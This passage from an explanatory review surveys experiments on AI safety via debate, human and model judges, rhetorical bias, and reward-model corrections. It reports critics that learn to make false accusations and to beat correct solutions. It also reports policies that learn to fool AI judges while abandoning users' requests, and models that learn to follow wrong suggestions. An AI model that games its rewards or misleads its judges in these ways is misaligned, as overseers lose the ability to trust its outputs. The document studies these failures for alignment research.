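| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Low end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% | 71.74% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| Correct answers | 77.30% | 75.85% |

Using the judge alone instead of the correct answers cost 4.67 percentage points of peak accuracy. The critic recovered 2.11 of them:

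(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The 45% figure can make a two-point improvement sound larger than it is, and small errors change it a lot. The critic would have recovered only 23% of the gap if accuracy with a critic were at the low end of its interval, and 66% if accuracy with the correct answers were at the low end instead. The result for correct answers comes from a single run. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

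Slower learning may explain some of the delay in exploiting the judge. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs to keep them stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. This probably doesn't explain all of the delay, because accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then held. When the team matched each role against slightly earlier and later versions of the other, neither seemed to be improving much after that point. A baseline with the same low learning rate would be a fairer comparison.

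### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critic's objections grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. The solver's accuracy collapsed. The critic must have been beating many correct solutions, so it can't have been winning only by finding real mistakes. Longer replies also tend to win on ChangeMyView, though length there may partly reflect better evidence.

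The team then limited the critic's objections to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised it for going over, though it could still reason privately at any length. Training became stable, and the results were similar at all three limits. The team thinks that exploiting the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training without a restriction like this. But a limit may also prevent the critic from fully explaining a subtle mistake.

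The limit didn't make the critic honest. Its usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end of training it rarely did, and it behaved just as it did when instructed to attack every solution. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems.

The team also tried a weaker judge, which had no private reasoning and was limited to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, the critic often made false accusations, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy close to what the standard judge had achieved with a critic. The reply made no difference with the standard judge.

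In a blog post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers say they mostly don't mind if the critic lies, because developers would keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the truth. But the same model played both solver and critic, and as critic it was rewarded for misleading the judge. We don't know whether that habit would carry over to its other work. The critic's behaviour is also some evidence that training for approval teaches manipulation, but we can't call it deception without knowing whether the critic recognised its accusations as false.

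### Better answers from a less reliable judge

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with a different result. Qwen3-30B was both solver and critic, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The solver became more accurate with or without a critic, so there was no loss for the critic to prevent. Accuracy was highest when training rewarded correct answers, lowest with the judge alone, and in between with a critic.

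The judge, however, became much less reliable. In the version where both sides spoke twice, it rejected more and more correct solutions after the first 50 training steps, because the critic had learned to harshly condemn every solution. When Wells and colleagues replaced the judge with a copy of the Qwen model, the same thing happened more slowly, and having a critic no longer made a clear difference to the solver's accuracy.

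A short calculation shows how the solver can improve while the judge gets worse. Let c be the share of the solver's answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

solver's average reward = c × a + (1 − c) × f

If a and f stay the same, raising c by one percentage point raises the reward by (a − f) points. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of correct answers (a) and 30% of wrong ones (f), and a harsh critic lowers these rates to 30% and 10%. The judge now rejects most correct answers, but the solver still does better by being right, because 30% is more than 10%. If the critic becomes so effective that the judge accepts only 2% of both, being right no longer raises the reward. This may have happened in DeepMind's runs without a word limit.

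The solver can also raise its reward by making its wrong answers more convincing (increasing f). A critic helps if it makes this harder than solving the problem.

The DeepMind team attributes the different results partly to the choice of problems. Wells and colleagues' starting model could already solve most of their problems and judge the solutions. DeepMind's researchers think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, a few hundred words. In DeepMind's experiment, the model still had to learn to solve the problems and to criticise solutions. DeepMind's model was also more capable, and training could adjust all its parameters.

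Wells and colleagues attribute their critic's behaviour to the fact that it always gains from a rejection and speaks last. But DeepMind's main version had both features, and its judge stayed reliable. The word limit seems at least as likely an explanation, because DeepMind's critic also exploited the judge until the team limited how much it could write. Both experiments are therefore evidence that an unrestricted critic is likely to learn to exploit the judge, and their results differ mainly in how much this harms the solver.

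Wells and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. The results come from one random seed and one set of problems, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts.

### Whether the critic has to learn

If a critic tends to become unfair during training, developers might prefer one that doesn't learn. Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, tested this idea without training any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 objections to each solution. In some versions it also wrote 20 replies to each objection, for a total of more than 52,000 texts per question at a cost of about $500. The researchers could then select harder for convincing solutions, convincing objections or both, and measure how often the selected solution was correct.

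The main experiment covered only 28 questions from programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. Selecting for the judge's approval alone made programming solutions less accurate, but improved accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic removed the loss of accuracy in programming. Selecting the critic's most convincing objections instead of using ordinary ones made no measurable difference on average.

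Debate did better on programming and puzzles even when Gould and colleagues gave the solver enough extra room for reasoning to match the length of the longest debate, so the critic's benefit there didn't come only from more text. On the proofs, the extra reasoning helped more than debate did, and adding a reply to the critic made the selected proofs less accurate.

One of the programming problems shows what a more convincing objection can look like. The program had to calculate how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point in a branching network. Its formula worked for the sample given with the problem but was wrong in general. Two objections used the same small network as a test, a centre with two neighbours, for which the formula gives 6. In one objection, the true answer was also worked out to be 6, so the program was judged to have passed. In the other, it was worked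 out to be 4, so the program was declared wrong. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct after reading the first objection and a 0% chance after reading the second.

Both objections were wrong about the answer, which is 5. Starting from the centre, the walker reaches a neighbour on every odd-numbered move. It takes three visits on average to reach both neighbours, and the third comes on move five. The winning objection used bad arithmetic but led the judge to the right verdict. A reward based on the verdict is the same for this objection as for a sound one, though it still steers the solver away from a wrong program.

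The finding that ordinary objections are good enough may not hold during training. Selecting among fixed solutions can't teach the solver to get past a particular critic, or reveal a tactic that works on every question. DeepMind's results suggest that such tactics are easy to learn. The solver's reward carried over to new problems much better when it came from the judge than when it was based on correct answers. The researchers suggest this is because a judge has similar weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skill is more specific. In preliminary runs with a critic that didn't learn, debate was no better than the baseline.

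*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller advantage for training the critic. The critic wrote tests for computer programs, and an outside check decided whether each test exposed a real error. The share of tests that exposed one fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the solver adapted to a fixed critic, but stayed above 39% when the critic trained alongside the solver. After training, the solver scored 92.1% on one programming benchmark with the fixed critic and 93.3% with the trained one.

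### Hearing both sides without any refutation

An earlier experiment also found that much of the benefit of debate did not come from skilled refutation. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, were the first to show that training models to win debates could make a judge more accurate. Like Khan and colleagues, they used stories the judge couldn't read. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to argue for assigned answers, and used as the judge a version of GPT-4 Turbo they had trained on human verdicts.

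Training debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points across 433 questions. The same kind of training made lone consultants more convincing but did not improve the judge's accuracy. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than untrained ones, whereas consultants seemed to quote less and mostly repeated themselves.

To find out why debate helped, Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge arguments from two consultants who never saw each other's work.

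| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Debate had a nine-point advantage over a single consultant, and seven of those points came from hearing both sides. The other two came from everything else, including the debaters' replies to each other and the effect of training against an opponent. Judges were as accurate in one-round debates, where nobody could reply, as in two-round debates.

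That training effect may still matter. When Arnesen and colleagues showed the arguments to a different judge, GPT-4o, the debaters' success rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51. Consultants seem to have learned more about the quirks of one judge, while debaters seem to have learned to argue in ways that convinced both.

### Training a prover and an estimator

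Prover-estimator debate should, in theory, give the opponent less reason to make unfair accusations, because the estimator does best by giving each of the prover's smaller claims an accurate probability. Guan and Hou tried to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play these roles on questions about long stories. Larger models checked the final claims. The estimator's penalty for each claim was

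(y − p)²

where p is its probability and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An estimator that always answers 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25 whatever the truth.

| What the theory assumes | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| The estimator's probabilities are accurate | They varied widely and did not improve consistently |
| Smaller claims support the main claim | They drifted away from it |
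| Both sides play close to their best strategy | The prover hardly changed, and its average reward stayed near or below zero |
| The final check is reliable | The rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

In a sample debate, the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every stage, although it had access to the story. The prover's smaller claims were largely unrelated to one another.

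Guan and Hou's evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that the problem is a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models learn through training, and not merely a lack of scale. The models were small, the debates were short, and the prover barely changed, so it can't show what a capable prover would learn. The experiment also didn't test arguments whose flaws are hard to find, which are the problem the protocol is meant to solve. It does show that a reward can favour honesty in theory without making a model honest in practice, but the models didn't learn to deceive effectively either.

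### Questions without checkable answers

Mathematics is a favourable subject for a critic because a solution contains specific steps that can be wrong, and DeepMind's judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems without help. In a separate test, the DeepMind team used correct answers to train the critic. It learned to recognise wrong solutions fairly well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The team suggests that the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too reluctant to change its verdict.

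Some open-ended writing can be broken into checkable claims. Wu and colleagues also trained models to write short biographies. The critic flagged one fact as likely wrong, and an automated checker compared it with Wikipedia. Unlike DeepMind's critic, this one was not rewarded for false accusations. In eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%, while training with an ordinary reward model raised it only to 72.3%.

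The critic could point out a doubtful claim, but the solver improved only if a reliable checker then determined whether the claim was true. When Wu and colleagues replaced the checker's verdicts with random ones in a test with a smaller model, accuracy fell slightly below where it had started, from 61.9% to 60.7%.

Many arguments on ChangeMyView contain claims of this kind. In the debate over speed limits, a critic could challenge an invented accident statistic, and a judge could look it up. But the statistic may not settle the question, which also depends on how to weigh freedom against safety. If judges can't tell good arguments from bad ones on that point, they will accept both about equally often, and training will reward whichever is more convincing.

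The DeepMind team suggests studying such questions by using a stronger judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for the truth. That judge may have its own weaknesses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports such an experiment without an opposing debater. Models trained against judges that reason before deciding also scored well with the stronger judge, by learning to write outputs that mislead judges.

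## How well human judges resist rhetoric when they hear both sides

The experiments on training debaters used language models as judges, because training requires far more verdicts than people can easily supply. But debate's inventors had human judges in mind, and people may have different weaknesses from models. Most experiments with people have measured whether debates make judges more accurate. A newer one measured whether a debater can win more votes by changing how it argues.

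### Whether debates make people more accurate

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, most of them experienced in competitive debate. They took turns as debaters and judges on questions about stories the judge couldn't read. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which one person argued for a single answer. When GPT-4 argued instead, judges did about equally well in debates (78%) and consultancies (80%).

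This may be because GPT-4 was bad at deception. People who argued alone for a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Adding an opponent helps little when the judge can already see through a lone consultant. Current models argue much better than GPT-4 did in 2023, so the results with human debaters are probably a better guide to debates between current models.

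Michael and colleagues also looked for the causes of the judges' mistakes in debates between people. A single mistake could have several causes.

| What went wrong | Share of wrongly judged debates |
|---|---|
| The debater with the right answer left out important evidence | 46% |
| The judge missed a clear argument for the right answer | 38% |
| The debater with the wrong answer appealed to a mistaken intuition | 29% |
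| The judge ended the debate after one round | 25% |
| Rhetoric and style won the judge over | 8% |

The last row represents only about two debates, but the researchers could count rhetoric as a cause only when they noticed its influence. Other people might be easier to sway than these judges, who knew how debaters argue and learned the right answer after every debate, which helped them improve.

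### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues tested debate on a subject about which people already have opinions, unlike the plot of an unfamiliar story. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether factual claims about the disease were true. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts and cited sources, and the judge could question them between rounds.

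| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate made both mainstream and sceptical judges about 7 percentage points more accurate. Its advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges, mainly because consultancy made them less accurate but made sceptics more accurate.

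Lone consultants were especially good at talking judges out of correct beliefs. In 76 sessions, a mainstream judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it. The judge ended with the right answer in only 39.5% of those sessions.

Debate also made judges' confidence in their verdicts more accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence in an answer and whether it was correct (1 or 0), so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. The consultancy score is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always reporting 50% confidence.

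In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgements on less familiar subjects from ten areas of science and technology. One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The right answer was that the United States banned such flights, and the wrong one was that it paid for research and then gave up. People who think nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft are more likely to choose the wrong answer. The researchers made sure that roughly half of the participants held a mistaken general belief of this kind.

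Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after judging a debate on it between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people corrected a wrong answer and four abandoned a right one. Among the 80 people who heard a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

People who start below 50% accuracy could improve just by guessing, but then about half of those who began with the right answer would have lost it. Only four of the 38 did, so the debates must have given them some useful information. The size of the benefit is less certain. Two other groups read the same kind of debates before discussing them, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. People with the mistaken general belief improved the most, from 20% to 44%, but more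 than half were still wrong.

These experiments suggest that debate makes people moderately more accurate, but the researchers never deliberately gave one side a rhetorical advantage. The debaters in the COVID-19 experiment relied mainly on conflicting evidence and rarely told stories or tried to build rapport.

### Giving one side a more persuasive style

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, did give one side such an advantage. They generated 68 debates about four short detective stories with known culprits. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers chose this suspect because many readers of the story had suspected that person. Both debaters presented facts from the story, argued for their accusation and rebutted the other side, under instructions not to invent evidence.

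In four of the debates, one for each story, neither side used a special style. In the other 64, one side used one of four styles designed to exploit a known bias in human judgement. The side using the style was right in half of these debates. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a small bonus for picking the side that accused the culprit.

| Style | What the debater did | Shift towards the styled side (points) | 95% interval |
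|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Built its case around the facts it had presented first | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as offering only two explanations when there were more | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Used more words and added a supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

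The overall shift of 8.6 points is statistically significant, but none of the four styles has a significant effect by itself. Only about 75 people judged each style, too few to detect an effect of this size reliably or to say which style works best.

The overall figure comes from comparing debates in which different speakers had the style. Participants chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker had the style, and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker had it. Half of the difference is the average shift:

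(66.9 − 49.7) / 2 = 8.6

This calculation assumes the style helps both speakers equally, which may be wrong. When neither speaker had a style, participants chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time. Compared with that baseline, styling the first speaker didn't seem to help, while styling the second speaker raised that speaker's share from 29.2% to 50.3%. This difference could be due to chance, since only 72 people judged the unstyled debates, or rhetoric may mainly help a side that would otherwise lose.

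Participants were right just over half the time, whether or not the debate contained a rhetorical style. We would expect no overall change, because the right and wrong sides used the styles equally often. The experiment had no group that judged the stories without a debate, so it can't show whether the debates helped.

### How much the experiment shows about debate

Liu and colleagues had six language models judge each styled debate and the unstyled debate about the same story. They kept a styled debate only if at least one model switched to the styled side and none switched away from it. Otherwise, they generated the debate again. In one of the debates they kept, the wrong side used jargon and all six models chose it, although five of them had been right without the jargon.

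Because of this filter, the 8.6-point shift probably overstates the effect of a typical attempt at these styles. But the filter also makes the experiment more relevant to training, because developers who reward a debater for persuading a model judge are also selecting arguments that sway a model. In this experiment, arguments selected that way swayed people too.

A more serious limitation is that the opponent never responded to the style. The researchers rewrote only one side's arguments and rebuttals and left the other side's speeches as they were, so the opponent had no chance to point out a fallacy or complain that a long speech added little. The experiment therefore shows that people often fail to discount rhetoric on their own, but not that they would still be swayed after an opponent had exposed it, as opponents in a debate are supposed to do.

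The models also used these styles only because the researchers told them to. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether training would produce such styles. It might produce verbosity, since DeepMind's critic wrote longer and longer objections until the team limited their length.

Only some of the styles are clearly manipulative. A fallacy presents a bad reason as a good one, and jargon can make an argument seem more expert than it is. But the verbose side gave an additional reason, and judges may have been right to give it some weight. Organising a case around facts the judge has already heard is ordinary good writing.

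### Whether judges notice the rhetoric

When asked after giving their verdicts, 55% of participants who had judged a styled debate said they had noticed bias in the arguments, compared with 49% of those who had judged an unstyled one. Only 30% correctly identified the styled side, and 11% identified the type of style.

People who identified the styled side had voted for it less often than people who didn't (48% of the time versus 63%). Noticing the rhetoric may have protected them, but they identified it after giving their verdict, so they may instead have looked for faults in the side they had already rejected. They were hardly more accurate than the people who didn't identify it. People who were already familiar with a style voted for the side that used it as often as people who weren't.

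One of the stories, about a stolen diamond necklace, suggests why people don't notice. The culprit was a guest whose pointed heels had left marks in the carpet, and the innocent suspect was a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets. Participants who based their verdict mainly on physical evidence were right 85% of the time (29 of 34), while the others were right 25% of the time (4 of 16). One participant chose the colonel because the pockets offered a better opportunity than the marks in the carpet, and called that side's argument, which was written in the verbose style, "more persuasive".

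We can't know whether the extra words changed this participant's mind, but the explanation mentions only the evidence. Rhetoric can change how important a fact seems, so someone swayed by it may feel that they are simply following the evidence. Across all four stories, people who relied on physical evidence still sided with the styled debater 69% of the time, so paying attention to evidence didn't protect them.

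### Speaking first or second

Participants in the detective experiment were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. In unstyled debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. Speaking order seems to have had a much larger effect than any style.

However, the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two. Among participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% for the first pair of stories and 51% and 29% for the second pair. People may have done worse on the second pair because those mysteries were harder.

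Even if order made no difference, there would be a one-in-six chance that the two easiest of four stories were the ones in which the culprit's accuser spoke first. The reported p-value of less than 0.001 was calculated as if every participant were separate evidence about speaking order, so it greatly overstates the certainty of the result. To measure the effect properly, researchers would have to present each story in both orders.

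Experiments with AI systems give conflicting results on which speaking position has the advantage. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports that agents who spoke first had more influence on a group's final answer, and that groups were less accurate when the strongest model spoke last. In political debates described in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the agents' attitudes leaned towards the first speaker's politics early on, but this effect was gone by the closing remarks. In the earlier experiment on debaters' beliefs, the model judge usually favoured the second speaker.

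The advantage seems to depend on the format and the judge. In their newer experiment, Carro and colleagues avoided the problem by having both debaters write at the same time and by generating debates in both orders.

### Whether several judges do better than one

A group of judges might be harder to sway than a single judge. Carro and colleagues tested this after the experiment by forming 72 groups of three people who had judged the same debate and combining each group's answers. The members of a group never met.

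| How the group decided | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by each judge's confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Other participants discussed the debate in small groups before giving a final answer. They were 63.0% accurate before the discussion and 62.2% accurate after it, so the discussion didn't help. The votes reuse answers from people in the other conditions, so they are not independent evidence that debate works.

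We can see what voting adds with a short calculation. If each of three judges has a probability p of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p² × (3 − 2p)

Majority voting makes a panel more accurate than a single judge on questions that most judges get right, and less accurate on questions that most get wrong. If three judges vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 65% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only about 35% of the time.

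If a persuasive style reduces each judge's chance of being right from 55% to 45%, the majority's accuracy falls from 57.5% to 42.5%, a drop of 15 points compared with 10 for each judge. Voting can cancel out mistakes that differ between judges, but it magnifies the effect of rhetoric that works on most people.

Weighting judgments by confidence has a similar weakness. Among people who judged debates about science and technology, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those whose confidence was at least 75 out of 100. But in the detective experiment, where many readers had suspected the wrong person, the most confident participants were right less than half the time, so giving them more weight could have made a group less accurate.

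The debates on science and technology improved language models' accuracy less reliably than people's. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this change was not quite statistically significant. The models could already answer many of the questions correctly before the debates, so they had less room to improve than people did.

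Carro and colleagues also put models on panels, with instructions that gave some of them correct beliefs about the topic and others mistaken ones. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When copies didn't have to agree, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on panels of seven that mixed different models. The members of these panels also had different demographic profiles, so we can't tell which kind of diversity mattered.

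### How debate can help while rhetoric still works

A debate can give judges useful information and still leave them open to rhetoric. To see how these effects might combine, suppose judges are right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it, as in the experiment on science and technology. Suppose also that a persuasive style gives whichever side uses it 8.6 points, as in the detective experiment. The experiments used different questions, so the results below are only an illustration.

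| Who uses the style | Judges' accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|
| Neither side, or each side equally often | 57.6% |
| Only the side with the right answer | 66.2% |
| Only the side with the wrong answer | 49.0% |

Even in the last case, judges are more accurate after the debate than before it, but the style cancels about half of the benefit. An average over debates in which both sides use the style equally often would hide this loss. The effect of rhetoric on accuracy therefore depends on whether debaters with wrong answers use it more, which they might, because they don't have as much good evidence to offer.

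### How training could amplify a small advantage

A shift of 8.6 points wouldn't matter much in a single debate, but training repeats the selection many times. Suppose a share q of a model's arguments use a certain style, and a styled argument beats an equally good plain one with probability w. If developers train the model to imitate the winner of each debate, the share after one round of training is

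q + (2w − 1) × q × (1 − q)

If the style wins a constant 58.6% of its contests with plain arguments and starts in 10% of all arguments, it appears in 36% after ten rounds and 77% after twenty, and passes 90% in the 26th round. This assumes that the model imitates winners perfectly and that neither judges nor opponents adapt.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a formula for each training step that resembles the covariance result of Shapira and colleagues. The formula is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. It implies that a trait can build up step by step because it tends to appear in successful responses, even if it contributes nothing to their success.

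One experiment trained a small language model to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test after only 100 training updates. Following suggestions had often led to the right answer in training, so the model learned to follow them even when they were wrong.

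Training could directly reinforce persuasive rhetoric, since rhetoric helps win the verdict that earns the reward. But the advantage shrinks as more debaters use it. If one model argues both sides, it may learn to use rhetoric on both, and the verdict would then depend on other things. The risk is greater when the two sides have different roles, such as solver and critic, because one role may offer more opportunities for rhetoric.

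An opponent could also learn to point out the rhetoric, which might stop it from spreading. Nobody seems to have tested this by training debaters on the verdicts of human judges. Researchers could start by repeating the detective experiment with opponents who respond to the styled speeches and measuring how much of the 8.6-point advantage remains.

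## How oversight by debate and reward design can allow for this

Developers can't stop people from liking rhetoric, but they can choose which votes to train on, correct the rewards and test the judges. Researchers have tested few of these measures for their effect on accuracy, and each has a drawback.

### Choosing which votes to learn from

Developers who want votes to reflect accuracy could start with communities that expect evidence. In Stanford's dataset, the obvious candidate is AskHistorians, whose moderators expect citations. Developers would also have to keep the web addresses that Stanford removed, so that someone could check the links. This seems sensible, but nobody appears to have tested whether a reward model trained this way gives true replies higher scores. AskHistorians is also the forum where Li and colleagues found that wordiness mattered most, so using it could strengthen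 a preference for length.

Timing needs a different correction. Stanford's rule removes the advantage of early comments but discards many of the most successful comments. Developers could instead train the reward model with how soon each comment appeared as an input, then enter the same delay for every response they score. Li and colleagues found that adding posting times helped predictions generalize to later comments, though they didn't measure whether the comments were accurate. If knowledgeable people also tend to reply early, this correction would remove some of the credit they deserve.

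### Correcting for length and formatting

Reward models learn formatting preferences easily. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) found that a standard reward model trained on data that favoured formatted responses chose responses with bold text 89.0% of the time and responses with lists 92.5% of the time. Filtering out the biased examples reduced the problem but made the reward model worse at other comparisons. A change to the training method brought both figures close to 50%.

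Most earlier corrections each dealt with one known bias. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes ODIN, a method that splits the reward into a length score and a quality score and discards the length score. Newer methods can edit an already trained reward model. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses internal features that respond to formatting, which raised accuracy by 7.3 points on a benchmark's hardest comparisons, where style and quality conflict.

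Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, correct several features at once. A reward model represents each response as a list of numbers, h, and multiplies it by a list of weights, w, to get the reward. For a feature such as length, the researchers find the direction C in which h tends to move as the feature increases. They then remove some of the weight in that direction:

new w = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

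If λ is 1, moving along C no longer changes the reward. The researchers choose λ separately for each feature so that the reward model doesn't lose much accuracy on ordinary comparisons.

Correcting five reward models raised their average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on one test, and from 32.8% to 50.8% on a set of human votes where style conflicted with people's preferences. The second gain is large, but the corrected models still did little better than guessing on those votes.

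The correction also affected language models trained on the reward. Training Qwen3-4B against the original reward model lengthened its average response from 274 words to 331, while training it against the corrected one lengthened it only to 285. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the responses and found less sycophancy with the corrected reward and no real loss of quality. The researchers didn't measure whether the trained models' answers became more accurate.

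"Bias-aware" can also describe reward models that are given explicit measurements of features such as length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) tested this with length, toxicity, refusals and similarity to the prompt. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model's ability to predict people's preferences rose from 0.74 to 0.84. Length alone raised it to 0.77. This doesn't correct the bias, because the model also gets better at predicting any preference for length.

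### Keeping approval apart from accuracy

Even a well-corrected reward model measures only approval. Developers could score accuracy separately, but adding that score to the approval score may not be enough. Suppose a true reply has an approval score of 0.60, a false one has 0.95, and accuracy earns a bonus of 0.30. The false reply still scores higher, 0.95 to 0.90. If replies had to pass a fact-check before approval counted, the true one would score higher.

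The best evidence for separate checks comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained models to write biographies and found that rewarding checked facts improved accuracy far more than an ordinary reward model did. But checking takes a lot of work, and it doesn't settle value judgements. A model could also pass the checks by making fewer claims or omitting awkward facts, and training would reinforce any false claims that the checker tends to accept.

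Records of online debates might be more useful for deciding what to check. Developers could train a model on deltas to predict which outputs will change people's minds, and send those outputs to fact-checkers. In the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues predicted would be most persuasive, the share of inaccurate claims was nearly twice the average, so checking those conversations first would find more inaccurate claims for the same effort. However, they predicted persuasion from how they had set up each model, and predicting it from a reply's text is much harder.

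Such a detector would also flag good arguments, so developers should check high-scoring arguments rather than penalise them. If they penalised high scores during training, a model could learn to persuade people in ways the detector misses.

### Judges that reason before deciding

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested whether more careful judges could make these corrections unnecessary. It used general requests without an answer key, with ratings from a large model, gpt-oss-120b, standing in for the truth. The researchers trained smaller judges to reproduce those ratings, some by rating a response immediately and others by reasoning first. They then trained language models to earn high ratings from these judges.

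With the judges that didn't reason, the judges' ratings of the language models kept rising while the large model's ratings of them fell. Using a bigger judge only delayed this. With the best reasoning judges, both ratings rose, but when the researchers read the outputs of the model they examined most closely, it had stopped doing what users asked. It had learned to write text that convinced judges this was correct. The text also misled GPT-4.1, which preferred this model's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Rewriting the large model's instructions to warn about the tactic didn't help.

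These judges had learned from both the large model's ratings and its written reasoning. When the researchers left out the reasoning, the language models fooled only the judge they trained against, and the large model's ratings revealed this. The judges may have learned the large model's blind spots along with its reasoning.

This is a problem for the DeepMind team's suggestion to use a stronger judge when the answers aren't known. Such a judge should at least be independent of the training judge, and people should still read the outputs. Developers also can't choose a judge just by how well it agrees with a better one. A judge that didn't reason scored 87.8 out of 100 for agreement with the large model, and a smaller reasoning judge scored 89.3, but training against them produced very different results.

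### Swapping the style between sides

In a debate, developers can measure how far a style sways judges by giving it to the true side in one version and the false side in another. Liu and colleagues built their detective experiment this way. Let p_true be the share of correct verdicts when the true side has the style, and p_false the share when the false side has it. Then

average accuracy = (p_true + p_false) / 2

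effect of the style = (p_true − p_false) / 2

The table shows three invented judges.

| Correct when the true side has the style | Correct when the false side has the style | Average accuracy | Effect of the style (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 60% | 10 |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 90% | 70% | 80% | 10 |

The judge in the top row is right 60% of the time on average, 10 points above chance, and the style moves verdicts by 10 points. The two numbers match by coincidence, as the other rows show. The judge in the middle row is equally accurate but ignores the style. If only false sides used the style, the top judge would do no better than a coin toss, which readers can't see from the 60% average.

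The audit's main burden is the number of verdicts it needs. With 100 verdicts on each version, the 95% interval for the top judge's 10-point effect would run from about 3 to 17 points. Measuring the effect to within 2 points would take about 1,100 verdicts on each version. The audit should also present each debate in both speaking orders and let opponents respond to the style.

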